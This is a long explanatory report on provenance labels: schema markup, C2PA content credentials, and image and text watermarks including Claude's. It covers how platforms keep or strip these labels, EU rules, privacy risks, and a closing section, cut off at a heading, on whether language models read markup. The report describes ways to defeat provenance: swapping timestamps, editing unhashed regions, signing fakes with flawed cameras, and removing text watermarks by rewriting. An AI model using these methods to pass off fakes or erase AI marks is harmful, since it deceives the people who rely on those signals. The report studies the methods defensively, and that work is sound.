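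Many sites keep markup that Google no longer uses. Google withdrew its special displays for FAQ and how-to pages in 2023, yet in May 2026 FAQPage markup was still on more than a million domains and HowTo markup on more than 100,000. Eleven of the 50 American news sites still included code that tells voice assistants which parts of an article to read aloud, though Google had dropped that feature too, according to the survey. Publishing software adds much of this markup automatically, and publishers have little reason to remove it.

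Publishers are less likely to keep adding ClaimReview simply by default. A template can fill in the publisher's name and the page's address, but somebody has to summarise each claim, say who made it and enter the verdict. Full Fact's plugin makes this work quicker but doesn't eliminate it. Fact-checkers could use a language model instead, but then an AI developer might as well have its own model read the article.

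Without Google's support for the markup, junk sites also have much less reason to pose as fact-checkers in their page code. The remaining labels may therefore be fewer and less well maintained, but more often genuine. If a popular AI assistant began favouring pages with ClaimReview, both junk sites and real fact-checkers would have a reason to use it again.

The satire tag has never been through this cycle, because no large platform seems to have promised to act on it. Some publishers could add it easily. The Onion and The Needling publish only satire, so either site could add the tag by changing its article template once. Cwmbran Life would have to override its usual setting for a single page on 1 April, and its publishing software may not offer that option. Software makers would have more reason to add the option if an AI company announced that it read the tag. Without such an announcement,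 the occasional prank on a real news site, which is the hardest kind of satire for a machine to spot, is also the most likely to be published as an ordinary NewsArticle.

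## How widely content credentials are attached and how often they are lost

Unlike the satire tag, content credentials have large companies behind them. C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*. Since August 2026, European law has required AI developers to mark what their systems produce. Nobody seems to publish the share of new pictures and videos that still carry a credential when somebody sees them, which would be the most useful number. The evidence comes from product announcements, a register of news publishers and a few tests in which people posted marked files to social media and checked whether the marks survived.

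### Cameras and phones

The flood photograph gets a credential only if the camera can sign it. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to do this, according to Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. The first camcorder with C2PA support, Sony's PXW-Z300, followed in 2025, according to Kodera (2026) in *AI Disinformation Spreading in Ukraine*, a column for the Japanese site ITmedia. Sony has since added video signing to some of its other cameras. Kodera also writes that more of the photographs reaching broadcasters now have credentials, but gives no count.

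Most people who witness a flood will film it on a phone. Only a handful of phone makers support credentials, and the owner has to switch the feature on, according to Epstein's *C2PA and media authentication*. Few people will have done that before an emergency. Epstein works for Magnet Forensics, which sells its own media authentication software and so has some interest in stressing what C2PA can't do.

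The device's maker also has to get the product through C2PA's conformance programme. As of 2026, a product that hasn't passed can't make signatures that validate as trusted, according to Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up*.

### AI generators

Epstein considers AI generators the biggest users of credentials today. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested how many generators mark their output. They asked ten popular tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools made only one of the two, so the researchers had 17 files, which they examined with four free checking methods.

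Fifteen of the files carried a machine-readable signal. Six of the ten tools (CapCut, Grok, Gemini, Adobe, OpenAI and Runway) attached a credential that a validator could check. Meta AI, HappyHorse and Kling AI used only ordinary metadata, though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Luma's two files had a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal.

OpenAI's marking is among the most thorough. In May 2026 it added the SynthID watermark to its images and announced that it had passed the conformance programme, which gives other companies' software a trusted way to read its credentials. Rijsbosch and colleagues found SynthID in files from Gemini and Runway. But a company's coverage can have gaps. When OpenAI launched its Sora video app in 2025, the version for software developers added neither a credential nor the visible watermark, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a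 fake video to 8 social apps* (2025).

These are also well-known commercial products. The Next Web points out that the makers of many other image generators have little incentive to mark their images, and someone planning a deception can use one of those generators.

### Newsrooms

The signature on a photograph usually names the maker of the camera or software, but a news organisation can also sign under its own name. IPTC, the press-standards body, keeps a list of publishers whose identity it has confirmed. The BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada took part in the programme's trial, and other publishers could join by the first public phase in 2024. The German broadcasters WDR and Deutsche Welle and the news agency Agence France-Presse have since joined. The list also includes France Télévisions, bringing the total to at least six, and IPTC reports that more publishers are obtaining certificates. A certificate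 confirms only the publisher's identity, not the quality of its journalism.

Far fewer publishers sign their work every day. IPTC's *FranceTV sign news broadcasts using C2PA* describes France Télévisions as the world's first news provider to sign its daily output routinely. The broadcaster posts signed copies of its 1pm and 8pm bulletins on its news site. No other publisher on the list seems to have announced anything similar, though some may sign without publicising it.

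An AI system may not recognise these signatures either, because IPTC keeps its list of trusted signers separately from C2PA's and is still working with validator makers to get it widely accepted. Until they adopt it, a validator may not recognise a properly signed BBC video as coming from a trusted signer.

Newsroom equipment is another obstacle, because a signed clip can lose its credential there before the public sees it. Kodera reports that Adobe Premiere can handle credentials but specialist news-editing programs do not, and that a broadcaster's video servers and encoders need to support them too. Kodera's list of jobs for broadcasters includes measuring how many credentials survive their own workflow.

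### How a file loses its credential

A credential is a block of data inside a file, and any program that saves a new version of the file has to do something with that block. Programs without C2PA support can destroy the credential in several ways:

- **Screenshots.** The phone or computer records what is on the screen and saves it as a new file. It copies the pixels and none of the original file's metadata.
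- **Re-encoding.** A program compresses the picture or converts it to another format. It may leave the credential out. If it copies the credential across unchanged, the hash no longer matches the file, and a validator will report a fault.
- **Resizing.** The program calculates new pixels, with the same result.
- **Uploading.** Social platforms often do all of this processing to save space, and some also remove metadata as a matter of course.

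Epstein writes that a single program without C2PA support permanently breaks the provenance chain. An honest picture editor could break it without noticing, since the photograph would look the same afterwards.

People can also deliberately strip the C2PA metadata from a file before posting it to a platform that checks for credentials. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) calls the ease of doing this a fundamental issue with C2PA.

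### What platforms did with marked files

The Washington Post ran the simplest test of this in October 2025, using a single Sora video. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, ran a much larger test that month and repeated it in March 2026 for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Rijsbosch and colleagues posted their 17 files in September 2026.

| Test | Material | Result |
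|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video on 8 platforms | 1 platform disclosed that it was synthetic |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 169 labelled (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos, 5 platforms | From 14% labelled on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads on 4 platforms | 36 labelled (61%) |

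The Washington Post found only one disclosure, on YouTube. Viewers had to open the video's description to see the label, which read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

Labelling seems to have improved since. Every platform except Instagram did better in Indicator's second audit than in its first. In September, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that Instagram labelled 14 of 17 uploads, compared with 15 of 105 images in March. TikTok labelled 10 of 17, X labelled 7 of 17, and YouTube, which received only the videos, labelled 5 of 8. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the March and September tests used different generators and the September test used only a few files and one account.

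IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* traces many of the failures in March to platforms looking for the mark in the wrong place, rather than to stripping. Meta AI put the mark in ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google put it in signed manifests that followed different versions of the C2PA specification. Instagram seemed to read only the ordinary metadata and LinkedIn only the manifests. Pinterest read both, but recognised OpenAI's simpler manifests and not Google's. IPTC recommends that generators put the mark in both places.

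TikTok supports the C2PA standard, but its labelling has been inconsistent. It joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, and The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports that more than 3 billion videos on TikTok have been marked as AI-made, through credentials, creators' own labels and watermarks. Calculating what share of TikTok's AI videos are marked would also require knowing how many there are. In the September test, TikTok labelled everything from Grok and Gemini but nothing from OpenAI or Runway, although all four tools attach credentials.

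A post can carry a label on the platform even when its file has lost the credential. The Washington Post found that all eight platforms had removed the credential. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, most of the original signals were gone. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added new signals, including a credential, to record its own AI label. An AI system may therefore find a video labelled as synthetic when it reads the post on the platform, but find no such signal in the downloaded file.

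These tests also used files whose marks were intact when the researchers posted them. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts to see what ordinary users encounter, and examined 500 by hand. They identified 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic AI fakes of things that exist or plausibly could, among those they found with keywords such as "flood", "war" and "trump". Only 14 of the deepfakes had a platform label. The researchers counted a post as fake only if they could see clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing ones.

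### Recovering a lost credential

If a screenshot has removed the manifest, a watermark or fingerprint can lead back to a copy that the signer has stored online. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends combining a manifest with a watermark, because the manifest can describe an edit precisely and the watermark may last long enough to help find the stored copy.

The September test gives some support for relying on watermarks. OpenAI's and Google's checkers could still detect their signals after the platforms had processed the files. Both companies use SynthID, so the watermark probably survived in files that had lost their metadata.

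But this recovers only part of the lost information. OpenAI presents SynthID as a way to tell that an image came from its tools, not as a link to a stored manifest. If a user posts a screenshot of an OpenAI image, the watermark may still show that it came from OpenAI, but the details of when and how it was made are gone. A stored manifest describes the image as it was when the signer stored the manifest, so it leaves out any later edits. Someone also has to keep the store running for as long as the image circulates.

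The right decoder can also be hard to find. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one of them. Rijsbosch and colleagues found SynthID in the output of only three of their ten tools. The flood photograph would have no backup unless the camera or the newsroom had added a watermark or stored a fingerprint before publication.

### What the law requires

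Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in machine-readable form. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date. Older systems had until 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Most of the tools in the September test were therefore probably still in their grace period, and more of them may mark their output now. The duty doesn't cover content already in circulation before August, but the European Commission recommends marking it where feasible, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

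The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in June 2026 to help companies comply. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) describes its two parts, one on machine-readable marks for companies that provide AI systems and one on visible labels for organisations that use them. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*.

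Users of AI systems have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest. People acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt, which could cover much of what appears on social media. Media companies also have an exception for text that has gone through their normal editorial review, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. A newspaper article can therefore legally contain AI-written text without a visible AI label.

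Article 50 doesn't require platforms to keep the marks that developers add. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, covers the largest platforms. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, it lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to reduce serious risks but doesn't make them compulsory. Guidelines on elections recommend that platforms keep labels on content when users reshare it.

California may close part of this gap. According to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, the state's AI Transparency Act is very similar to Article 50 and came into force on the same day. From January 2027, California is also due to require large platforms to make provenance information "conspicuously available". China legally requires marking too, under measures its internet regulator issued in 2025.

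### Marks in text

Signed metadata doesn't suit ordinary prose because it stays in the file when someone copies a paragraph, so developers have turned to watermarks in the wording itself. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the company's method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A language model often has several suitable next words, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally picks between them using a random number. With the watermark, it uses a secret key and the preceding few words instead. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can check how closely the word choices match it.

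Watermarks are easier to detect in longer text. Suppose, as a simplification, that every choice is between two equally good words. Ordinary text will then agree with the key about half the time, and the chance that 20 choices in a row all agree by luck is about one in a million. If Claude corrects only three words in somebody's essay, the chance that all three agree by luck is one in eight, which is too high to prove anything. Factual passages and computer code are also harder to watermark, because they often allow only one right word.

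The watermark shows that Claude probably helped produce the text, not that it wrote it. A translation gets the full watermark even if a reporter wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word. In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, Masnick (2026) objects that a label this imprecise also flags people who use AI because they have a disability or aren't native English speakers. An AI system that distrusted all marked text would wrongly distrust their writing too.

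Claude's text watermark is not hard to remove. Anthropic acknowledges that rewriting every word removes it, and CREATe reports that a developer, Guillaume Meyer, has released a tool that he says does the same. According to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*, OpenAI reportedly built a text watermark years earlier but held it back because people could get around it.

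OpenAI began extending its marking to text in the EU in October 2026. Anthropic marks text worldwide, because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists models as old as Claude Opus 3, though the mark is unreliable for several older models if a developer changes the settings that control how varied the wording is.

Only approved organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, can use Anthropic's detector for the watermark in Claude's text. Nobody else can detect the mark, so for now it is of little use to another company's search assistant.

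### The privacy objection

Some people would be safer if their credentials were lost. Masnick quotes a report in which the human rights group WITNESS describes a hypothetical documentary filmmaker whose editing software supports C2PA. The software adds the name and email address she entered at installation to every file she exports, unless she changes a setting in an advanced panel she has never opened. She films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation, but the file still contains her name.

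The report also warns that someone who collected an activist photographer's credentials over several months could use the times, places and device numbers to map the photographer's movements. It adds that checking a credential can leave a record of who checked it, and that a government could require journalists to register before their work can carry a verified credential, without any change to the C2PA standard.

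Kate Kaye's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, published by the World Privacy Forum, raises similar concerns. Kaye notes that C2PA intends creators to opt in and lets them remove some sensitive details, such as location, but not every kind. Product makers also may not follow the guidance. In its own study of possible harms, C2PA concedes that removed information "may still be accessible" in some cases and that governments could abuse the system.

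The core C2PA standard has left out personal identity since 2024, but that doesn't help the filmmaker, whose software uses the optional identity extension by default. Anthropic's own watermark and credentials contain nothing that identifies the user, so nobody can trace a marked text to a person through the mark.

The EU law doesn't expose the filmmaker either, because it requires marks on AI output and she used no AI. She has C2PA software because her distributors insist on it. WITNESS generally supports AI transparency rules and objects mostly to default settings and to what governments might add later.

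The filmmaker could protect herself by making a screen recording of the clip, which would not carry the credential. But if her software had also added a watermark that linked to a stored manifest, an AI system asked to check the recording might still recover the manifest and show her name to whoever had asked.

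## How signed credentials can be forged or made to mislead

A credential that survives uploading can still mislead. Someone may alter the file or the credential without the validator detecting it. A genuine camera may sign a picture that it never took. A credential may also pass every check while other evidence in the same file, such as a watermark, contradicts it. Better validators could detect many of the alterations, but a genuine camera's signature looks the same whether the picture is real or fake.

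*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study so far of altered files and misused keys. Most of the team works at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Neal Krawetz, who runs the forensics company Hacker Factor, has been examining C2PA since 2021. Edward Zieglar works at the US National Security Agency. In its 2025 guidance, the agency recommended credentials and expected C2PA's specification to become an ISO standard soon, but the team thinks the specification isn't ready.

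### How the UMBC team tested C2PA

Golaszewski and colleagues read the C2PA specification for gaps, ran sample files through several public validators, took pictures with a Pixel 10 phone and reviewed the conformance programme that certifies products. They also carried out what they call the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols. In such an analysis, researchers describe an exchange of messages mathematically, and a program works out how the exchange could unfold if an attacker interferes. Their full technical study covers version 2.2 of the specification, and their shorter policy paper of 23 April 2026 extends the conclusions to versions 2.3 and 2.4.

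They judged C2PA against five goals. On their reading, the specification itself claims only two of these:

- **Claim integrity:** a validator can detect tampering with the signed statements.
- **Weak file integrity:** a validator can detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers.

The team added three that they think any such system needs:

- **Timestamp agreement:** the camera and the validator agree on when the signing happened.
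- **Validator consistency:** validators with the same trust lists and the same version of the specification reach the same verdict.
- **Strong file integrity:** a validator can detect a change to any part of the file.

They concluded that C2PA meets none of the five, a harsher judgment than they had given two months earlier. The announcement of a February talk, UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), acknowledged that C2PA makes tampering with the signed statements evident, but called this goal insufficient.

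The April verdict on that goal depends on attacks that use stolen or misused keys. If validators keep accepting a key after its owner reports it stolen, the thief can rewrite the statements and sign them again. That is a serious weakness, but someone without a key still can't rewrite the statements undetected. The team found no fault with the underlying cryptography, only with the way C2PA uses it.

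### Changes that the signature does not cover

C2PA allows a hash to exclude parts of a file, partly for privacy. If the hash excludes a picture's location, the photographer can delete the location without invalidating the picture's credential, but anyone can also change the location.

Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the GPS location out of the hash. Golaszewski and colleagues put a false location into a Pixel photograph, and Proofmode Verify, a C2PA-certified validator, displayed it without detecting the change. The same method could make the flood photograph appear to come from another town. The team proposes that the hash protect the whole file, and that photographers be allowed to remove sensitive details through additional signatures.

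The parts of a file that the hash skips can even be used to make a picture seem older than the events it shows. *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) includes an image of the winning EuroMillions numbers for 28 August 2026. According to its credential, the image existed hours before the draw. Buchanan did not tamper with the independent authority that supplied the time. Such an authority signs a hash to certify that the data behind it existed by a certain moment, but this proves nothing about data that the hash leaves out. Buchanan used the skipped parts of the file to show numbers that nobody knew when the authority signed. He notes that the picture, which he made as a demonstration, is a crude fake.

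The UMBC team found a separate problem with the timestamps. The camera's signature protects the picture, and the timestamp protects the signature, but nothing the camera signs refers to the timestamp, so someone can remove it and attach another. The team did this to an image, and validators displayed the altered date with no indication that it might not be the original. The team had predicted this gap from a formal analysis, in which the camera and the validator agree on the signed statements but not on the time.

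C2PA (2025) keeps trust lists for both signers and time-stamp authorities, but this does not help if the replacement time stamp comes from an authority on the list. An honest authority certifies only the current time, so a replacement will normally be later than the original. Someone could use a later time stamp to make content from last year's flood look as if it came from last night. The lottery image was instead new content made to look old.

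The team suggests including a timestamp in the signed statements, where any swap would be detectable. Google's Pixel 10 instead certifies the time itself, so it can sign without a connection. Buchanan had not tested that feature but was sceptical of it.

### Genuine keys and false pictures

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in firmware released on 27 August 2025. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that a photographer, Adam Horshack, got the camera to sign an image from a second camera without a C2PA certificate. The signed file passed the online checker of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes credentials.

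Horshack then got the Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), this was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen. A flaw in one of the camera's shooting modes let it use its own key to sign a picture it had not taken, so Horshack did not have to steal a key or break a signature.

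Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. New users could no longer install certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing pictures until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud service. Later that month, Nikon told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the feature, and that they could no longer use the credentials on their pictures as proof.

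The fakes still passed because the available validators could check whether a certificate had been revoked, but did not do so by default. When Horshack forced the check, his images failed. He thought Nikon had done all it could, and he asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to make the check automatic.

Golaszewski and colleagues found that the problem still existed in 2026. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature on Horshack's AI image as valid, while Verifieddit called it invalid. Both tools were certified products, and neither mentioned the revocation.

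The paper's dates do not quite agree. It puts Nikon's revocation of the certificate in November 2025 and the Adobe result "over six months later", which would be May 2026 at the earliest, but the paper is dated 23 April 2026. PetaPixel's report suggests an earlier revocation, because forced checks were already failing by 22 September 2025. Six months after that is late March 2026, which is consistent with the paper's date. On either date, Adobe's tool still accepted the certificate months after Nikon revoked it.

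### Why a revoked certificate can still pass

Adobe's tool may not have broken any rule. C2PA makes the online check optional because asking an authority about a certificate can reveal which file somebody is examining. Signing software is supposed to check the certificate's status just before it signs and store the result in the credential, but that result can't show whether the authority revoked the certificate later.

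Under version 2.3, a validator that finds no stored revocation status for a certificate and chooses not to look it up must record that it skipped the check. This record is a notice, not a failure, so the manifest can still count as Valid, and as Trusted if its certificate is on the list. Where an authority offers no way to look up a certificate, the validator must treat it as not revoked, even though its status hasn't been checked.

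In an older method, an authority publishes a list of all the certificates it has revoked. C2PA bars signing software from using this method because the lists can be long and slow to download. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that lists would protect privacy better, because a validator that downloads the whole list does not reveal which certificate it is checking.

People who check files online may already have little privacy. *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (McCollum, 2026) summarises the UMBC team's evidence that a website that checks uploads receives the whole file, its metadata, the user's internet address and the time of the check. Even checks that ran on the user's own device sent a request to a server every minute, which would show how long an investigator spent on a picture.

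### A forged Pixel photograph

The Pixel Camera app holds the highest security rating that C2PA's conformance programme currently offers, and Google describes the design behind it as "Secure from silicon to applications". In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (August 2026), Buchanan published an AI-generated image whose valid credential describes it as an unedited photograph from that app. He also posted a video that YouTube wrongly labelled "captured with a camera".

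Buchanan defeated the checks meant to detect a tampered phone and could then sign any file he liked. He chose the Pixel because it was the strongest example. Young and colleagues at Microsoft had considered phones safer than personal computers because of checks like these, so his result weakens one of their reasons for trusting a phone's signature more.

He argues that Google cannot realistically fix the problem on existing phones, because some of the weaknesses are in the hardware. Later phones may be harder to attack, but he wrote that at the time anyone could produce such forgeries without special equipment. He had reported the weaknesses to the companies concerned at least 90 days before he published.

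Strict revocation checks would help less here than in Nikon's case. Nikon knew that every certificate from a particular period was suspect and could revoke them all. Here, an authority can't revoke the certificate used to sign a forged photograph until somebody recognises the forgery. Some systems also use a new certificate for each picture to protect the photographer's privacy, so revoking one would invalidate only one fake.

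### Verdicts that depend on the tool and the date

Validators have also disagreed about images other than Nikon's. Golaszewski and colleagues tested several widely used tools and found that they could disagree about whether an image's credential was valid, and even about whether AI had made the image.

Some of this disagreement can occur without anyone making a mistake. A validator has to support only one version of the specification, and it may ignore any part of a manifest that it doesn't recognise. Two validators can also use different trust lists. But the team wants validators with the same version and trust lists to agree, and it attributes the differences to missing information, lenient rules and weak certification.

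The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares C2PA's certification programme to those for Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, and presents it as a formal way to ensure that products are secure and work together. Golaszewski and the rest of the UMBC team, however, found that certification depended largely on what companies reported about their own products, and that nobody examined how the products worked or read their code. They also found that the programme set no security requirements for validators. They reviewed version 0.1, so the programme may have become stricter since.

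A genuine credential can also later fail validation. An image from a C2PA pilot at the Arizona Secretary of State's office passed validation in January 2025. A year later, the checkers from Adobe and the Content Authenticity Initiative rejected the unchanged file. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, which invalidate any credential that has no trusted timestamp.

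C2PA's introduction to version 2.3 describes a photograph whose credential "would remain valid indefinitely", which is true only if the signer obtained an optional timestamp and validators still recognise the authorities involved. The UMBC team notes that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months and creditors to keep some financial records for 25 months. An archive could meet either requirement and still have files that validators reject.

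### When the watermark contradicts the credential

A credential can also mislead when the signer leaves something out, even if the signing software works as designed and nobody alters the file or misuses a key. Nemecek and colleagues, whose experiment was cited earlier as a reason to check watermarks even when a credential is valid, call the result an "authenticated fake".

The researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open AI model, and prepared them in four ways. The first set had neither a watermark nor a credential, and the second had only a watermark. The third had the watermark and a valid credential disclosing that AI had made the picture. The fourth had the watermark and a valid but misleading credential, which recorded only an edit in a photo program. They also compressed, cropped or simulated a screenshot of the watermarked images before attaching the misleading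 credential. That made 3,500 test files, of which 2,000 were authenticated fakes.

The paper describes the misleading credential as differing from the honest one only in lacking the field that discloses AI generation. This slightly understates the difference, because the misleading credential also contained false information. It replaced "created" with "edited" and named a photo editor instead of the AI model.

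The watermark was Meta's Pixel Seal, which hides 256 bits in an image's pixels. The researchers counted it as present if they could read at least 192 of the bits (75%) correctly. If each bit read from an unmarked image is like a coin toss, a decoder should get about 128 right, with a standard deviation of 8. A score of 192 is eight standard deviations above that, so it would almost never happen by chance. The unmarked images averaged 50.2% of bits correct, and the marked ones averaged 99.9%. No marked image fell below 90%, even after the cropping or the simulated screenshot.

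The proposed cross-check compares the two signals:

| | No AI watermark found | AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| No valid credential | No evidence either way | Probably AI, with no history to compare |
| Valid credential that discloses AI | Accepted on the credential alone | The signals agree |
| Valid credential that does not mention AI | Accepted on the credential alone | Contradiction |

The cross-check sorted all 3,500 files correctly. The perfect score isn't surprising, since the researchers knew which watermark to look for, had its decoder and had chosen an especially durable one. They did not test files with a credential and no watermark. If a weaker watermark did not survive editing, as they warn it might not, the false credential would be the only signal left and the cross-check would accept it.

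The researchers also submitted one watermarked AI image to the Content Authenticity Initiative's public checker in three forms. Without a credential, the checker found nothing to report. With the honest credential, it identified the image as AI-generated, and with the misleading one, it presented the image as edited by a person. Its only warning was that it did not recognise the research certificate, and a certificate from a recognised authority would have removed that warning. Microsoft's scheme would then also miss the contradiction between the credential and the watermark, because it stops once it finds a trusted manifest that matches the file.

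When an image's credential and watermark contradict each other, something is wrong, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which to believe. Someone could open a watermarked AI image in an editing program, adjust the colours and export it with a credential that mentions only the adjustment. C2PA does not require the program to look for a watermark first, so the user may not have meant to hide anything. The watermark can also be false. Nemecek and colleagues cite research in which attackers moved watermarks from one image to another, and Young and colleagues list watermark forgery as a possible cause of some mismatches. A forger could add an AI watermark to a genuine press photograph to make it look synthetic.

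The simplest remedy that Nemecek and colleagues suggest is to have signing programs check for an existing watermark before they issue a credential. This would catch careless users' mistakes as they happen, but every program would need every company's decoder, and many companies don't share theirs.

### Photographs of screens

Even if C2PA adopted every repair these researchers propose, someone could still display a fake image of a flood on a good monitor and photograph it with a certified camera. The camera would sign an accurate record that it took the picture, with the correct time and place. The hash would cover the whole file, the certificate would be valid and every validator would accept the file. Nobody would have grounds to revoke the certificate, because the camera worked as designed.

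This differs from Nikon's flaw, which the company could fix. Golaszewski and colleagues accept that C2PA was not designed to catch this kind of deception, but they criticize some of its promoters for overstating what credentials can show.

Other evidence may still expose the trick. If the fake on the monitor has a watermark, a decoder might still detect it in the photograph. Nemecek and colleagues simulated a screenshot, which copies pixels directly, so their results don't show how well a watermark survives a camera lens, screen glare and a slight tilt. A camera that recorded the distance to different parts of the scene could also reveal a flat surface. But photographs of printed pages and televisions are often legitimate, so a flat subject would not prove that the picture was a fake.

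### What C2PA has changed

C2PA does not seem to have published a direct reply to the April analysis. Its general position, that a credential does not guarantee that its statements are true, is a fair answer to the complaint that a camera can photograph a screen. But it doesn't address the complaints about timestamps and revocation, which concern whether validators can detect tampering and misused keys.

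C2PA has repaired flaws before. According to its version history, version 2.1 of September 2024 dealt with every security vulnerability publicly disclosed by then. C2PA (2026) announced version 2.3 in February and promised "Stronger security" through changes to how it validates data and detects tampering. Golaszewski and colleagues confirm that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro both include some of their suggestions. One was probably the new option for signing software to state which specification version it follows, since the team had complained that this was missing.

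Version 2.3 also clarified how validators should handle answers about revoked certificates but still left the online check optional. It weakened another protection by letting a second hashing method skip parts of a file, a change meant to add flexibility. Version 2.4 followed in April 2026, and the UMBC team found that it addressed none of their remaining concerns. Buchanan made the lottery image after that release, and in October he noted that version 2.4 still allows a hash to skip parts of a file.

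The team mainly asks for strict checks for revoked certificates, timestamps that nobody can swap, protection for the whole file, consistent validators and independent security audits. They advise against relying on credentials for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures until C2PA makes these changes. They still call C2PA a promising idea and would like to connect it to fact-checking services and to the original sources of files.

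### What an AI system should make of "valid"

Suppose a user uploads the flood photograph and asks an assistant whether it shows last night's flood in their town. The assistant's validator returns only "valid".

A one-word verdict doesn't show whether the hash covered the location, because it omits the validator's notice about skipped parts. If the assistant can't find out what was skipped, it should trust the location no more than it would a caption. A replaced timestamp could also make an old picture look recent, so the assistant should search for earlier copies before telling the user that the picture is from last night.

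The word also doesn't show whether anyone checked for revocation. The assistant's developer can require the online check and treat the revocation status as unknown if the check was skipped. The privacy objection is weaker here than for somebody working alone, because the query would come from the company's servers and would not identify the user. The developer could also keep a list of devices with known flaws. In September 2025, the assistant could have used such a list to identify signatures from the Z6 III as untrustworthy while most validators were still passing them.

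A second validator can expose some errors, but agreement between two validators means little if both skip the revocation check. If they disagree, the assistant should tell the user that the result is unsettled. It should do the same when a credential marks a file as "edited" and a watermark marks it as "AI", reporting both rather than favoring the credential because its signature looks more official.

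An "invalid" result is just as easy to misread. The Arizona image failed validation although nobody had altered it, so an assistant that called this genuine government file a forgery would be wrong. The assistant needs to know why validation failed, because an expired certificate and a mismatched hash call for very different answers.

If the flood photograph passes all of these checks, the assistant can tell the user that a particular make of camera probably took it, and roughly when. The checks can't show whether the camera was pointing at a real flood or at a screen displaying one. Weather reports, other people's pictures and eyewitnesses can help establish that.

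## Whether language models notice labels and act on them

A label can affect an AI assistant's answer only if the label reaches the language model and the model uses it. AI companies publish little about how their tools prepare web pages for a model, so most of the evidence on whether labels reach it comes from search marketers, who hide a fact in a page's code and ask a chatbot about it. Academics have studied more carefully how models use information about a source, but they have mostly tested the names of newspapers and websites, not satire tags or content credentials.

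### Prices hidden in the code

In October 2025 the search-optimisation company searchVIU put up a page for an invented product, GEO Bears, with prices in eight different places. One price was in visible text, another appeared only after the page ran JavaScript, and a third, €8.99, was only in a JSON-LD block. The rest tested combinations of these and two older formats, Microdata and RDFa, which attach structured data to the page's ordinary HTML. The company's *Schema Markup and AI in 2025* describes the results.

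None of the five AI systems found the €8.99 price. ChatGPT found three prices, all in visible text, and Gemini found the same three plus the JavaScript one. The results for the other three systems are weaker evidence. Claude missed every price, including the visible ones, so its failure with the JSON-LD may have had nothing to do with markup. Perplexity and Google's AI Mode answered from their search indexes instead of fetching the page. Even after indexing it, Perplexity found only one price and AI Mode only two.

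Stan Ventures, a marketing firm, reports a similar test by Julio Guevara, who made two pages for an invented item. Gemini and ChatGPT could answer questions about the page with both visible text and markup, but not about the page with only markup. The second page was otherwise blank, though, and a tool might fail on a blank page for other reasons.

DEJAN's *Does Schema Help With “AI”?* describes a third test that involved asking GPT-5 in ChatGPT what its browsing tool had supplied from a page with structured data. GPT-5 answered that it had received only plain text. When asked to reproduce the page, it left out the markup. A chatbot's account of its own tools is weak evidence because it may be a guess. The reproduced page is somewhat better evidence, but the request was for a Markdown version, which would normally leave out hidden code anyway.

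Much of a modern web page is code for menus, advertising and visitor statistics, and a model is slower and more expensive to run if it has to read all of it. Tools that extract the main text therefore usually discard everything inside the page's script elements. JSON-LD is stored in a script element, so a satire tag written in it would usually be discarded too.

### An address on a page about ducks

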